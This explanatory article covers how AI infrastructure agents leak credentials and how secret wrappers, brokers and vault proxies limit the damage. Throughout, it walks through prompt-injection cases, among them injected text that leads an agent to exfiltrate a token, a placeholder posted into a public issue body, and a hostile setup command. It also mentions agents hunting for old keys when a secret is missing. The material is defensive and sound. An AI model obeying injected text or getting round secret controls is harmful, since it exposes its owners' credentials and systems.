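# Keeping credentials away from AI agents in automated infrastructure operations

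## What a credential is and how AI agents expose one

A credential is something that proves identity or permission to a service, such as a password, an API key, a token or a private key. Most credentials in a modern company pass between machines without anyone typing them. A web application presents a password to its database, a backup script presents a key to a storage service, and a deployment tool presents a token to the cloud account where it creates servers. The secret is the credential's plaintext value, meaning the actual characters of the password or key. It has to stay confidential because it is often the only thing the service checks.

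AI agents have begun to do some of the work that needs these credentials. In an infrastructure agent, a language model receives a goal, such as finding out why last night's database migration failed, and chooses commands that other software runs on real servers and cloud accounts. The agent needs passwords and keys for the same reason the backup script does. But an agent can copy anything it reads to somewhere else, so engineers have started to build systems in which the agent refers to a secret only by name and a trusted component outside the agent supplies the value. These systems leave open whether the agent can still get hold of the secret, and how much harm it can do using credentials it never sees.

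### Bearer tokens and secret stores

Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity. An API key in a web request is the usual example, and a database password is close to one when the database accepts connections from anywhere on the internet. If a credential is stolen, the owner cannot retrieve the copies and can only rotate it, which means issuing a new one and having the service refuse the old one.

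For this reason, careful organisations keep their secrets in a secret store, a service that encrypts them, controls who may fetch them and records each fetch. A program's configuration then contains only a secret reference, a name like `prod/orders-db/password` that points to a secret in the store, so someone who steals the reference does not get the secret's value. Many projects instead put the secret itself in a settings file on the developer's machine, often called `.env`, which the program loads when it starts.

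### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as read a file or run a command. The agent's commands and code normally run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. The harness adds each command's output to the context window, the text the model receives at one step, which also holds the user's instructions and any files the agent has opened. It then calls the model again with the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a response with no tool call.

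*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists memory as a standard part of an agent, along with the model, its tools and the environment the tools act on. Some agents keep that memory between sessions, so text that enters it in one session can reappear months later. A sandbox does little to prevent this, because tool output has to leave the sandbox for the agent's loop to work.

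### One password and its copies

An AI agent can expose a credential while doing reasonable work, without any attack. For example, a developer might ask an agent why a migration fails in a project whose `.env` file holds the production database password. The model generates a call to read the configuration files, which a human engineer would also check. The harness opens `.env` and returns its contents, which puts the password in the context window.

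The model usually runs on its provider's computers, so the next step sends the context window there, including the password. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, tells its customers that a secret in a prompt or an opened file reaches the model unless a check on the developer's machine blocks it first. Harnesses generally resend the conversation, including the password, at every step. How long the provider keeps the password depends on the contract and the settings. The provider's copy may well be the best protected of the copies, but the owner of the database cannot inspect it.

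Meanwhile, the harness saves a session history to disk so the developer can resume the work tomorrow. The model then tests the connection with a command that contains the password. The harness logs that command, as does any central logging system the company runs, and the shell may save it in its history. If the connection fails, the error message may include the whole connection string, which puts the password back in the context window as tool output. Kim and colleagues list unintended tool output and logging among the ways agents leak personal data, and passwords can leak in the same ways.

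Finally, the agent writes a small repair script and copies the connection string into it. Endor Labs, another security vendor, warns that coding assistants can read `.env` files and copy the values into the code they generate. Git, the version-control system most software projects use, keeps every saved change, or commit, so a password removed in a later commit is still readable in the earlier one.

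One request to read a file has produced copies of the secret in at least five places, each with its own readers and retention period, and only rotating the secret makes them all useless. People also put secrets in files that agents read automatically. Coding agents read a project's instruction file at the start of every session, so a secret in that file enters the context window before the agent begins any work. Radware's *The New .env*, a vendor study of keys exposed in such files, found that a person had typed in the key in more than eight of ten cases.

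### Why an ordinary program is easier to trust

The backup script also reads a secret, but few people worry about it because its author fixed in advance what happens to the value. The script loads the key, passes it to the storage service's login function and does nothing else with it, which a reviewer can confirm by reading the code. Even if a file being backed up contains a request to send the key to a stranger, the script just copies the request like any other data.

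Kim and colleagues contrast conventional software, which follows largely pre-programmed workflows, with agents, which can decide their workflow as they go, based on the task and the text they read. An agent receives instructions and data together in one context window. Prompt injection exploits this by using text in something the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a line in an error log, to make it follow someone else's instructions. An attacker who can get a sentence into that log could steal a secret without access to the agent's machine or the secret store, as long as the agent reads the log while it holds the secret and has some way to send text out.

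Microsoft (2026) found an opening of this kind in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, inside automated workflows on GitHub. The agent processed descriptions and comments that outsiders can write. The harness could strip secrets from the environment of shell commands, but this protection did not cover the separate file-reading tool, through which the agent could obtain the workflow's API key. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Microsoft advises treating a workflow as high-risk when it combines untrusted GitHub text with access to secrets, file-reading tools or outside communication.

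The difference between ordinary programs and AI agents is one of degree. Ordinary programs also print secrets in crash reports, and attackers have long been able to inject commands into badly written database queries. But a programmer who finds one of these bugs can fix it and be fairly sure it is gone. Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection and measure how often it does, but nobody can yet inspect a model the way a reviewer inspects a forty-line script and say where a secret will go.

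### Reading a secret and using it

Reading a secret and using it are separate abilities, though ordinary programs nearly always have both. A program that gets its password from a settings file, for example, has to read the password to use it. An agent can read a secret when the plaintext value enters its context window or is stored where its commands can print it. An agent can use a secret when it can cause a service to act on the credential's authority, such as by running a query on the database.

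A broker lets an agent use a secret without holding it. It is a trusted component between the agent and a service that holds or fetches the secret and uses it for the agent. For example, the agent submits a query, the broker logs in to the database, and the agent receives only the rows. Other designs put a placeholder value in the agent's environment. The agent's software sends the placeholder as if it were the secret, and a trusted component replaces it with the real secret on the way to the service. In either design, a prompt injection that makes the agent print everything in its context window should not reveal the secret.

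An agent that can use a secret without reading it has to act through the broker, and only for as long as the broker allows, whereas someone who has read the secret can use it from another machine long after the agent has shut down. Through the broker, however, the agent can still do everything the credential permits, which may include deleting the database. The agent may also be able to use its access to read a secret. A service that repeats request headers in its error messages would deliver the secret to the agent as tool output, and an account with permission to create new keys would let the agent create one and read it.

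### How often secrets leak in ordinary work

The broadest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets and scans public commits on GitHub. It found 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*. GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

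This correlation is not enough to conclude that the agent doubles the risk. GitGuardian itself warns against treating the gap as a simple tool failure, and its report describes other changes over the same period, including more lines of code and more non-developers building applications. If commits made with Claude Code are larger on average, or belong to projects that connect to more outside services, they would leak more often per commit even if the agent never copied a secret. A fair test would have the same developers do the same tasks with and without the agent.

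The security company Apiiro's narrower study traced a single mechanism, which makes it more informative about cause. Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. A user who tires of the questions can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code then saves a permission rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project folder. The rule may be a general pattern or the exact command. If it is the exact command, any password in it is saved in plain text, as iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* explains. A developer writing on the site ironPeak found his own approved commands, secrets included, in a file he had committed. He writes of the permission prompt, "you glance at it for half a second and hit allow."

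Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026. The most detailed breakdown of its results is in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026):

| Where Apiiro looked | Extent of the search | Secrets found |
|---|---|---|
| Current public copies of the local settings file | 104,185 files in 103,617 repositories | 1,379, in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of that file in git history | not stated | 734 more, in 509 repositories |
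| Shared settings files, chat transcripts and other agent files | 76,011 shared settings files, plus the rest | 426 more (by subtraction) |
| All of these | | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

Press accounts sometimes confuse the rows. For example, InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) presents 1,122 as a count of secrets, but it is a count of files.

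Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced (49%), a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the settings file. Apiiro takes this to mean that Claude often commits the file itself. Because 1,105 is so close to the 1,122 current files with secrets, it almost certainly describes the first row of the table, while the total of 1,994 includes the other rows. The 49% therefore applies to the smaller group and should not be extended to all 1,994. It also doesn't establish that Claude's commit introduced the secret, only that Claude contributed to some change to the file.

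Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that it comes from the Claude Code harness rather than the model. A more careful model would therefore not necessarily fix it. Apiiro compared sixteen coding agents and confirmed only for Claude Code that the harness writes complete approved commands to a project file by default. Other products leak secrets too. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* lists agent memory files, deployment notes and the auto-approve settings of Microsoft's VS Code Copilot among the places where Apiiro found them.

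The size of the problem is uncertain. Apiiro and GitGuardian both sell security products and gain from alarming totals. Apiiro did not try any of the credentials. It counted a secret as real if it matched a provider's key format or appeared next to the address of a public server, and only one of the organisations it notified confirmed that its key had been live. About 1.1% of the public files held a secret, but that rate may not hold for files that never became public. Lakera, another security firm, did find working credentials when it looked for the same settings file in packages on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. Of the 428 files it found, 33 held live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

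Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed part of the account. He wrote that Claude Code excludes the file from git when it creates it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. Claude Code does exclude the file, but only in one user's git settings on one computer, so the exclusion does not protect a clone on another machine or a file that somebody has already committed. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian then examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. This is fairly strong evidence that the files were not made by hand, but it does not show who committed them.

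GitGuardian, in the same Infobae article, counted 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. These figures are much larger than Apiiro's because they cover everything that reached GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including what owners have since removed. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had dropped to 959 by October. GitGuardian does not know why it fell. Cherny has said that Claude Code now defaults to an automatic mode that relies less on saved rules, which would fit the decline, but he also conceded to a reader that this mode can save such commands too.

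Cherny also recommended the secret scanning that GitHub and similar sites offer. Scanning helps, but scanners mostly search for the recognisable formats of provider keys, so they can miss a password typed after `mysql -p`, which looks like an ordinary word. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, while neither flagged 215.

### Four requirements for a platform

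Apiiro tells developers to rotate every credential the file has held, and from then on to refer to secrets through environment variables instead of typing them into commands. This keeps the value out of the saved rule, but an agent that can run commands can usually still see the value by printing its environment variables. To stop the copying at its source, a platform needs use by reference, where the agent handles only a secret reference or a placeholder and the value exists only in components that the agent cannot read.

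Hiding a credential from an agent does not reduce the access it grants, so the platform also has to limit that access. A role is a named identity with a fixed set of permissions, which an agent receives for one kind of work. Least privilege means giving each role only the permissions its work requires. An agent whose role only allows reading performance data cannot use that role to delete a database, whatever text enters its context window.

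Secrets will sometimes be unavailable because a store is down or somebody has moved a file. A system fails closed if it stops or refuses to proceed when a required secret or check is unavailable, instead of using a substitute. This is harder to guarantee with an agent than with a script, because an agent trying to finish a task may look for an old key in another folder or fall back on a default password.

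Finally, an owner who discovers a leaked credential needs to be able to find out whether anyone has used it. In half of the repositories with exposed settings files, the file had been there for at least 217 days. An audit log, a protected record of who requested or used which secret, when, and with what result, can show whether the credential was used if every use passes through a component that writes to the log. But if six agents log in with one shared password, the log shows six logins by the same account without identifying which agent made each one. Help Net Security counts this loss of attribution among the main reasons to give each agent its own identity.

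## AWS: a wrapper that fetches the secret for a single command

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, released a secret-safety skill for coding agents on 17 June (AWS, 2026). A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that a harness can load into an agent's context window. AWS built this one for Secrets Manager, its secret store, and offers it for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the other harnesses its agent toolkit supports.

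Without the skill, an agent with shell access and the right permissions can fetch a secret with one command, `get-secret-value`, which prints the plaintext into the context window. The skill has the agent write a secret reference into an ordinary command instead, and a small script, `asm-exec`, fetches the value and passes it to that command. The database or web service that the agent logs in to doesn't need to change, so this is one of the easier forms of use by reference to adopt.

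### What a reference contains

AWS writes its references in double curly brackets. The password in its PostgreSQL example looks like this:

`{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/db-creds:SecretString:password}}`

The word `resolve` marks the text for replacement, and `secretsmanager` identifies the store. Up to four parts follow, with colons between them:

| Part | What it selects | If left out | In the example |
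|---|---|---|---|
| Secret name | An entry in the store, by its name or its full AWS address | Not allowed | `prod/db-creds` |
| Field | The kind of value; only text (`SecretString`) works | `SecretString` | `SecretString` |
| JSON key | One item from an entry that holds several | The whole entry | `password` |
| Version | A version of the secret, by its label | `AWSCURRENT` | Left out |

The reference ends with a JSON key because a Secrets Manager entry often holds a username and a password together, as named values in JSON. The example uses two references to the same entry, one ending in `username` and the other in `password`.

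When rotation of a secret is complete, Secrets Manager moves the label `AWSCURRENT` to the new version, so a reference that doesn't specify a version picks up the new password without anyone editing the command. The label `AWSPENDING` marks the new version while rotation is under way.

A stranger who finds this reference in a log still learns that an entry named `prod/db-creds` exists and that it probably belongs to a production database.

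### From the agent's command to the database and back

AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* gives a command for an agent that a developer has asked to show a few rows from a table of users. The command is `asm-exec --` followed by a normal call to `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program. The call contains the database's address, references to the username and password, and a query for the first ten rows.

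When the harness runs the command, `asm-exec` scans it for references. For each one, it tries a local service, the AWS Workload Credentials Provider, which keeps recently fetched secrets in the machine's memory. If that service is not running, `asm-exec` signs a request with the AWS credentials available on the machine and sends it to a server that AWS operates for agents. The identity behind the request must have permission to fetch that secret either way.

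Next, `asm-exec` replaces the references with the real values, starts `psql` as a separate program (a child process) and waits for it to finish. `psql` logs in to the database, runs the query and prints the rows. The harness then adds this output to the context window. When `psql` exits, its copy of the password disappears from memory.

According to the skill's instructions, `asm-exec` replaces all the references in a single pass so that a secret whose value happens to look like a reference does not trigger a second fetch. The instructions also explain that the script avoids AWS's standard command-line tool when it fetches a value, because that tool would print the plaintext to its output, where other software could capture it.

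The local service refreshes each secret every 300 seconds by default, and AWS warns that it may return an old value if the secret is rotated between refreshes. An agent's login could therefore fail for up to five minutes after a rotation, even if its command is correct.

If the agent in the earlier migration example had worked this way from the start, a reference would have appeared instead of the password in the context window, the provider's copy of it, the session history, the shell history and the permission rule that Claude Code saves after "don't ask again". The agent could also put the same reference in its repair script, as long as the script runs through `asm-exec`. This is a substantial gain because many leaks come from ordinary work of this sort.

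The rows from the database get no such protection. A table of users is likely to contain names and email addresses, which are sent to the model's provider along with the rest of the context window. If the table contains API keys, the agent reads those too.

### Written guidance and a hook

AWS describes the skill as two layers of protection. One is the written guidance, under which the model must not fetch secret values by any mechanism or read them from the local service, and must use references with `asm-exec`. AWS says the guidance also leads the agent to ask what the developer wants to do with a secret. A developer who types "get me the database password" usually wants to connect to the database, and the agent can build a command that connects without displaying the password.

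The guidance works only if the model follows it. A model can overlook an instruction in a long session, or a prompt injection can cause it to follow a different one.

The other layer is a hook, a check that the harness runs before each tool call. It blocks direct fetches of secrets through AWS's command-line tool, code that uses AWS's programming libraries, the local service, and tools that connect to the agent by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. When the hook blocks a call, it sends the agent a message that points to `asm-exec`, so an agent that has forgotten the guidance is reminded of it when it tries a direct fetch.

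The harness enforces the hook regardless of the model's compliance, but it must first load the hook. AWS notes that hooks load when a session starts, so a developer who installs the plugin mid-session has no hook until the next session. The skill's instructions also place the hook's definition in a folder for Claude Code, so a team that uses another harness would be wise to confirm that a direct fetch is refused.

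A hook also can inspect only the tool call, which may reveal little about what a program will do once it starts. *Protecting secrets*, a UT Austin lecture, recounts an attack that the security group 0DIN demonstrated in June 2026. Researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent ran a setup command recommended in an error message, and the command fetched outside code that gave the attacker a shell with the developer's permissions. The demonstration is good evidence that hostile code can reach the developer's account through a tool call that looks routine, though it did not test AWS's skill.

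Once a command runs through `asm-exec`, the secret bypasses the context window on its way to the child process, and this step does not depend on the model. But the model still chooses whether to use `asm-exec` and which command to run with it.

### Why AWS does not call it a security boundary

AWS said in its announcement that developers could use secrets "without ever exposing secret values to the underlying model or session logs". But in its documentation, AWS calls the skill a "best-effort defense, not a security boundary", and says it prevents the most common kind of leak but cannot stop every form of evasion.

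The documentation is correct, because a security boundary has to hold even when the code on one side of it is hostile. For example, a database enforces a security boundary when it rejects a request to delete a table because the account lacks permission, regardless of who wrote the request or why. The AWS skill cannot offer a comparable guarantee because of how it works.

The agent chooses the command that receives the secret and then reads what the command prints. AWS documents no step in which `asm-exec` checks that the program suits the secret or removes the secret from the output. In the PostgreSQL example, the password goes to the right database because the agent wrote the right address. AWS's MySQL example also takes the address from the secret store, which guards against a mistyped server name, but the agent could still write a different address into the command. Even without an attacker,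 a failed login may be enough to print the password, as in the migration example.

The password also appears in the child's arguments, the text that follows a program's name on the command line. Operating systems tend to treat arguments as public. Smallstep, a company that sells certificate software, describes a script that exposed a private key and a bearer token because Linux lets any process read the arguments of any other. AWS warns users of its command-line tool that background utilities might have access to what they type. A short query exposes the password only briefly, but many companies run monitoring software that logs each new process with its arguments, and the password would stay in those logs until they are deleted.

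Some of AWS's own examples leave the secret in place after the child process ends. One passes a database password to a Docker container (an isolated, packaged program) as an environment variable, which Docker keeps until somebody deletes the container. Another, in the skill's instructions, writes a password into a temporary configuration file, which remains on disk and normally belongs to the same user account as the agent. UT Austin tells students to reject temporary plaintext files because the agent and every other process of the same user can read them, even with strict file permissions. AWS's statement that the plaintext exists only in the child process is true of the PostgreSQL example but too strong for these two.

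The most basic difficulty is that the machine still has permission to fetch the secret, because the script needs it. In the usual installation, the script runs under the same user account as the agent's other commands, so those commands have the same access. Only the guidance and the hook discourage the agent from fetching the secret directly. AWS describes the local service's "domain of trust" as usually the entire host, meaning that everything on the machine has to be trustworthy for the secrets to be safe.

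`asm-exec` is only partly a broker, as the introduction defines the term. It fetches the secret on the agent's behalf, but then gives it to a program the agent chooses, and it is not really outside the agent's reach. UT Austin presents a similar wrapper, `with-secrets`, which decrypts one file and supplies its contents to one command. A policy limits which project folders may use which secrets. The lecture describes that policy as a guardrail against accidental exposure, not a boundary against code that can read the decryption key. The same distinction applies to the AWS skill.

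Whether a guardrail is enough depends on the agent's work. A developer who watches an agent edit trusted code mostly needs protection against the agent carelessly copying secrets, and the skill provides a good deal of that. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers and runs unattended on production servers needs stronger protection. AWS recommends adding least-privilege permissions, network rules on which requests may reach Secrets Manager, and monitoring through its CloudTrail audit log. Requests that the local service answers from memory do not appear in that log.

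### 1Password's `op run`

The password manager 1Password has a similar command, `op run`, though the company made some different choices. According to its documentation page, *run*, the user sets an environment variable to a reference such as `op://app-prod/db/password`, which gives the vault, item and field. `op run` then fetches the secret and starts a child process with the real value in that variable.

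An environment variable is somewhat more private than an argument, because Linux normally hides it from other users' processes, though not from the same user's. 1Password tells people to assume that programs on their computer can read the environment of any other program they run. Using environment variables instead of arguments therefore helps on a server with many users, but makes little difference when an agent runs in the developer's own account.

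`op run` also conceals secrets in the child process's output. If the process prints the database password, the agent sees "concealed by 1Password" instead. This would hide the password in a connection string printed after a failed login, provided it appears there in its original form. But concealment is optional, and an agent that writes the command can turn it off.

The two products also differ in how a person authorises access. When `op run` works with 1Password's desktop app, it asks for a fingerprint or password in each new terminal window. According to 1Password, the approval covers a whole account and expires after ten minutes of inactivity or twelve hours at most. On macOS and Linux, it also covers other shells started in the same window. A developer who approves one command may therefore be approving everything the agent does with that account from the same terminal.

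When an infrastructure agent runs at night, nobody is there to touch a fingerprint reader. For automated work, 1Password offers service accounts, which an administrator can restrict to particular vaults. But a service account has its own token, so the machine again holds a credential that can fetch others. 1Password has also introduced a Credential Broker, which gives automated workflows short-lived access without a service account token to manage.

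### Changes that would separate the agent from the secret

Most of these weaknesses arise because the agent, the wrapper and the permission to fetch secrets share one user account. Operating systems prevent one ordinary user from reading another's private files and process memory, so an administrator could run the agent and the wrapper under separate accounts. AWS's local service provides a starting point because, according to AWS, its installation script creates an access token that only members of a particular user group can read. The administrator can add the wrapper's account to that group and leave the agent's account out.

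The child process would also have to run under the wrapper's account, or the agent's other commands could inspect it. The wrapper should not pass the password as an argument, because arguments appear in process listings. UT Austin recommends using standard input instead, the channel through which one program feeds text to another. These protections assume that the agent cannot become an administrator of the machine, since an administrator can usually read everything on it.

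Giving the wrapper its own AWS role would let AWS reject the agent's direct requests for secrets even if they got past the hook. The agent's role would have no permission to fetch secrets, and the wrapper's role could fetch only the ones on its list. This works only if the agent cannot obtain the wrapper's credentials. Software on a server rented from AWS can usually obtain the server's role from anywhere on the machine, so attaching a new role to the same server would achieve little. The wrapper would be safer on its own server or in a container that the agent cannot enter.

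Even with separate accounts and identities, the agent can choose the command. This is more dangerous when the wrapper has privileges the agent lacks, because a wrapper that runs any program the agent requests gives the agent use of the wrapper's account. An administrator therefore also has to decide in advance which commands the wrapper may run, which secret each program receives, and which service it contacts.

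Condukt, a framework for building agents, implements part of this idea. Developers declare each secret in code and can limit a tool to a single program, such as `gh`, GitHub's command-line client. The model can run different `gh` operations, but it cannot use the tool to run another program or change the environment variables. Before the model receives the tool's output, Condukt also replaces exact copies of any secret that is at least four bytes long. Replacing shorter values would garble too much ordinary text. The restriction disappears if the developer also gives the agent Condukt's general shell tool, which receives the same secrets.

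Condukt's documentation warns that redaction is "a safety layer, not a permission model". In the PostgreSQL example, an agent restricted to a fixed program, address and secret could still submit a query that empties the users table. The administrator can prevent this by also restricting the agent to a fixed query, or by storing the password of a read-only database account.

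## Anthropic and OpenAI: placeholders replaced outside the sandbox

AWS's wrapper usually runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell services that run agents on the provider's own computers, so the provider can run the agent's commands in a sandbox and keep the credentials elsewhere. A customer of either service can store an API key in the service's vault, a small secret store. The sandbox receives only a placeholder. After a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) replaces the placeholder with the key.

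### Why Anthropic moved credentials out of the container

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's Managed Agents service originally kept the harness, the session's history and the sandbox in a single container, so code that Claude wrote ran alongside the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the credentials. An attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

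Security was only one reason for the redesign. When a container failed, the session's history was lost with it, and engineers could not properly debug a container that also held user data. Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the container, and moved the credentials out in the same change. The harness now calls the container like any other tool and replaces it if it fails.

A more familiar protection is to narrow a token's scope, the set of actions it permits. Anthropic calls this an obvious mitigation, but objects that it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". For example, an administrator might give an agent a token that can only edit files in one repository, assuming that file edits do little harm. But a capable agent could edit a build script, which the company's deployment system would then run with much greater permissions. The administrator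 would have to foresee this when choosing the scope, and models keep getting better at finding such routes.

The argument is a good reason not to rely on scopes alone, but it applies to the proxy too. An agent that reaches the repository through a proxy can make the same edit to the same build script. Moving the token out of the sandbox makes it harder to steal but does not change its permissions. Anthropic does not seem to dispute this. *How we contain Claude across products* says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production.

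### Git tokens and tool servers

Anthropic first used two arrangements without placeholders, one of them for Git. While the sandbox starts up, the service uses the repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox. It also configures the copy's remote, the setting for where Git sends changes, to use the token. The agent can then run `git push` and `git pull` without handling the token.

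It is less clear whether an agent could have found the token by looking for it. Git normally keeps a remote's address in a plain text file, `.git/config`, and if the address contains a token, any command in the sandbox can print it. Anthropic's engineers do not explain how they avoided this. *Managed Agents*, a reference guide to the service, circulates in a public code package and describes a safer arrangement, in which the token never enters the container and a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to each request. The guide appears to be more recent than the engineers' account, so the service probably works this way now.

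The other arrangement was for tools that connect through MCP. Many of these use OAuth, a standard by which a user approves access and the service issues a token. Anthropic stores the OAuth tokens in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, the call goes to a dedicated proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault, calls the outside service and returns the result, so neither the harness nor the sandbox ever holds the credential.

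In the current service, the proxy uses the tool server's address to find the right credential, according to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*. The agent's definition contains this address but no token, as Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* shows. Many users can therefore share one agent, while each session uses its own user's vault.

Infrastructure agents use many command-line programs that expect an API key in an environment variable, and an MCP proxy is little help with these. Anthropic later extended its vaults to cover them. *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the variable holds a placeholder inside the sandbox, and the real key replaces it in the request at the network boundary. OpenAI's vaults work in much the same way.

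### A request to GitHub

OpenAI's guide to vaults includes a complete example. A developer stores a GitHub token under the variable name `GITHUB_TOKEN` and lists `api.github.com` as the only host that may receive it. The developer then starts a session with this vault attached, and the session's network settings let the sandbox connect to the same host. Finally, the developer asks the agent to run this command:

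`curl https://api.github.com/user -H "Authorization: Bearer $GITHUB_TOKEN"`

The program `curl` sends web requests, and this one asks GitHub for the details of the account that owns the token. Suppose the placeholder is `ph_7f3a`. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The shell replaces `$GITHUB_TOKEN` with the content of the variable, so `curl` receives `Bearer ph_7f3a`.
2. The request leaves the sandbox with `ph_7f3a` in its `Authorization` header.
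3. The proxy confirms that `api.github.com` is on the credential's list and replaces `ph_7f3a` with the real token.
4. GitHub receives an ordinary authenticated request and returns the account details, which the harness adds to the context window.

If the agent prints the variable, it gets `ph_7f3a`, so any copies in logs or files contain only the placeholder. AWS's references give the same protection, but a program on the agent's machine can exchange a reference for the secret, while nothing in OpenAI's sandbox can exchange a placeholder for it.

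Now suppose a prompt injection in a bug report makes the agent send the same header to `collector.example`, a server the attacker controls. The shell again inserts `ph_7f3a`. If the sandbox's network settings do not allow that host, the connection fails. If they allow it, the request can go out, but the proxy does not supply the token because `collector.example` is not on the credential's list.

OpenAI does not specify what the server receives instead. Anthropic says its proxy leaves the placeholder unchanged, so the attacker would receive the literal text `ph_7f3a`, which is useless because only the proxy for that session can turn it into a token. Limiting a secret to particular destinations is called host binding.

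### Why the proxy has to read encrypted traffic

HTTPS encrypts a request between the program that sends it and the server that receives it. An ordinary proxy between them receives the name of the destination host but cannot decrypt the data it relays, so it cannot find a placeholder in the request.

The solution in Anthropic's guide to secure deployment is a proxy that terminates TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. The encrypted connection from `curl` ends at the proxy instead of at GitHub. The proxy decrypts the request, changes the header and sends the result to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.

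Normally `curl` would refuse such a connection, because the proxy has no valid certificate for `api.github.com`. The operator therefore adds the proxy's own certificate authority to the authorities that programs in the sandbox trust. The proxy can then issue itself a certificate for any host name. Pluto Security (2026), a security firm, examined Anthropic's sandbox from the inside and found such an authority there in April 2026, before Anthropic offered environment-variable credentials. OpenAI's guide does not describe its proxy's certificates, but that proxy must also decrypt the traffic to change a header.

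One drawback is that whoever runs the proxy can read everything the sandbox sends and receives over these connections, including any credentials that the developer did not put in the vault. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities may also reject the proxy's certificates. The proxy also becomes the main target for attackers. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products held up but a proxy it wrote itself failed, and it advises other companies to be wary of custom components.

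OpenAI's proxy supplies secrets only to HTTPS destinations. Over plain HTTP, the real token would leave the proxy unencrypted, and anyone on the route to the service could copy it.

### Two lists of hosts

An agent usually needs to connect to some hosts that shouldn't receive its GitHub token, such as `pypi.org` for downloading packages. With only one list of allowed hosts, any site the agent could download packages from could also receive the token.

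In OpenAI's system, `allowed_domains` lists the hosts that the sandbox can reach, and each credential's `allowed_hosts` lists the destinations that can receive the secret. If the developer restricts the network, a host such as `api.github.com` has to be on both lists to receive the secret. OpenAI's sandbox guide says the restricted mode accepts up to 100 exact hostnames, and a redirect to another host fails unless that host has its own entry. But network access is open unless the developer or a template restricts it. In an open sandbox, the credential's list still protects the token, but the agent can send source code or customer data to a host such as `collector.example`.

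Anthropic has the same two lists but lets the developer drop the credential's list by marking the credential "unrestricted". The proxy then inserts the secret into requests to any host the sandbox can reach. Anthropic's technical reference, *Credentials*, warns that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go. If that policy is also open, the `collector.example` attack succeeds. The agent sends `ph_7f3a`, the proxy replaces it with the real token, and the attacker receives the token even though the agent never read it.

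The sandbox's list can also be longer than the developer expects. When Pluto Security allowed a test sandbox to reach only `api.github.com`, it found that Anthropic had added six more hosts for its own operations, including the error-reporting service `sentry.io`. Anthropic may have changed this since, but a developer should fill in the credential's list even when the sandbox's list looks short.

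### How the two services differ

Both companies are still developing these features, and Anthropic labels its vaults a beta. As of their current documentation, the main differences are:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts that may receive the secret | Up to 16 host names, IPv4 addresses or wildcards, or any host the sandbox can reach | Exact host names only |
| Where the proxy substitutes it | Headers and body, unless the developer turns one off | Headers only |
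| New value during a running session | Takes effect without a restart | Requires a new session |
| Deletion during a running session | Takes effect without a restart | Does not stop the session |
| Sandboxes on the customer's machines | The customer must run a proxy | The customer must run a proxy |

In Anthropic's lists, `*.example.com` matches every subdomain, such as `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` itself. A wildcard saves work when a service uses many subdomains, but it is dangerous on a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain, because an attacker can sign up and get one that matches. OpenAI's exact names are more tedious to maintain but avoid this risk.

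Substitution in the body carries a less obvious risk. If a prompt injection makes the agent post a comment containing the placeholder on a public GitHub issue, the comment travels in the body of a request to `api.github.com`, an approved host. With body substitution on, the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real token, and anyone could read it. The comment would contain only `ph_7f3a` if substitution were limited to headers. Anthropic recommends the header-only setting for most services because agents often build request bodies from the content they are working with. However, if a developer omits the setting, the proxy substitutes credentials in both headers and bodies.

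The rotation rules matter most after a leak. According to Anthropic's announcement, a running session will pick up a new value on its next call, but according to its documentation, the service looks up credentials again periodically, so there may be a short delay. An OpenAI session keeps the old value until a new session starts. If the owner has already revoked the old token at GitHub, the agent's requests begin to fail. Otherwise, the agent keeps using a token that the owner believes is gone.

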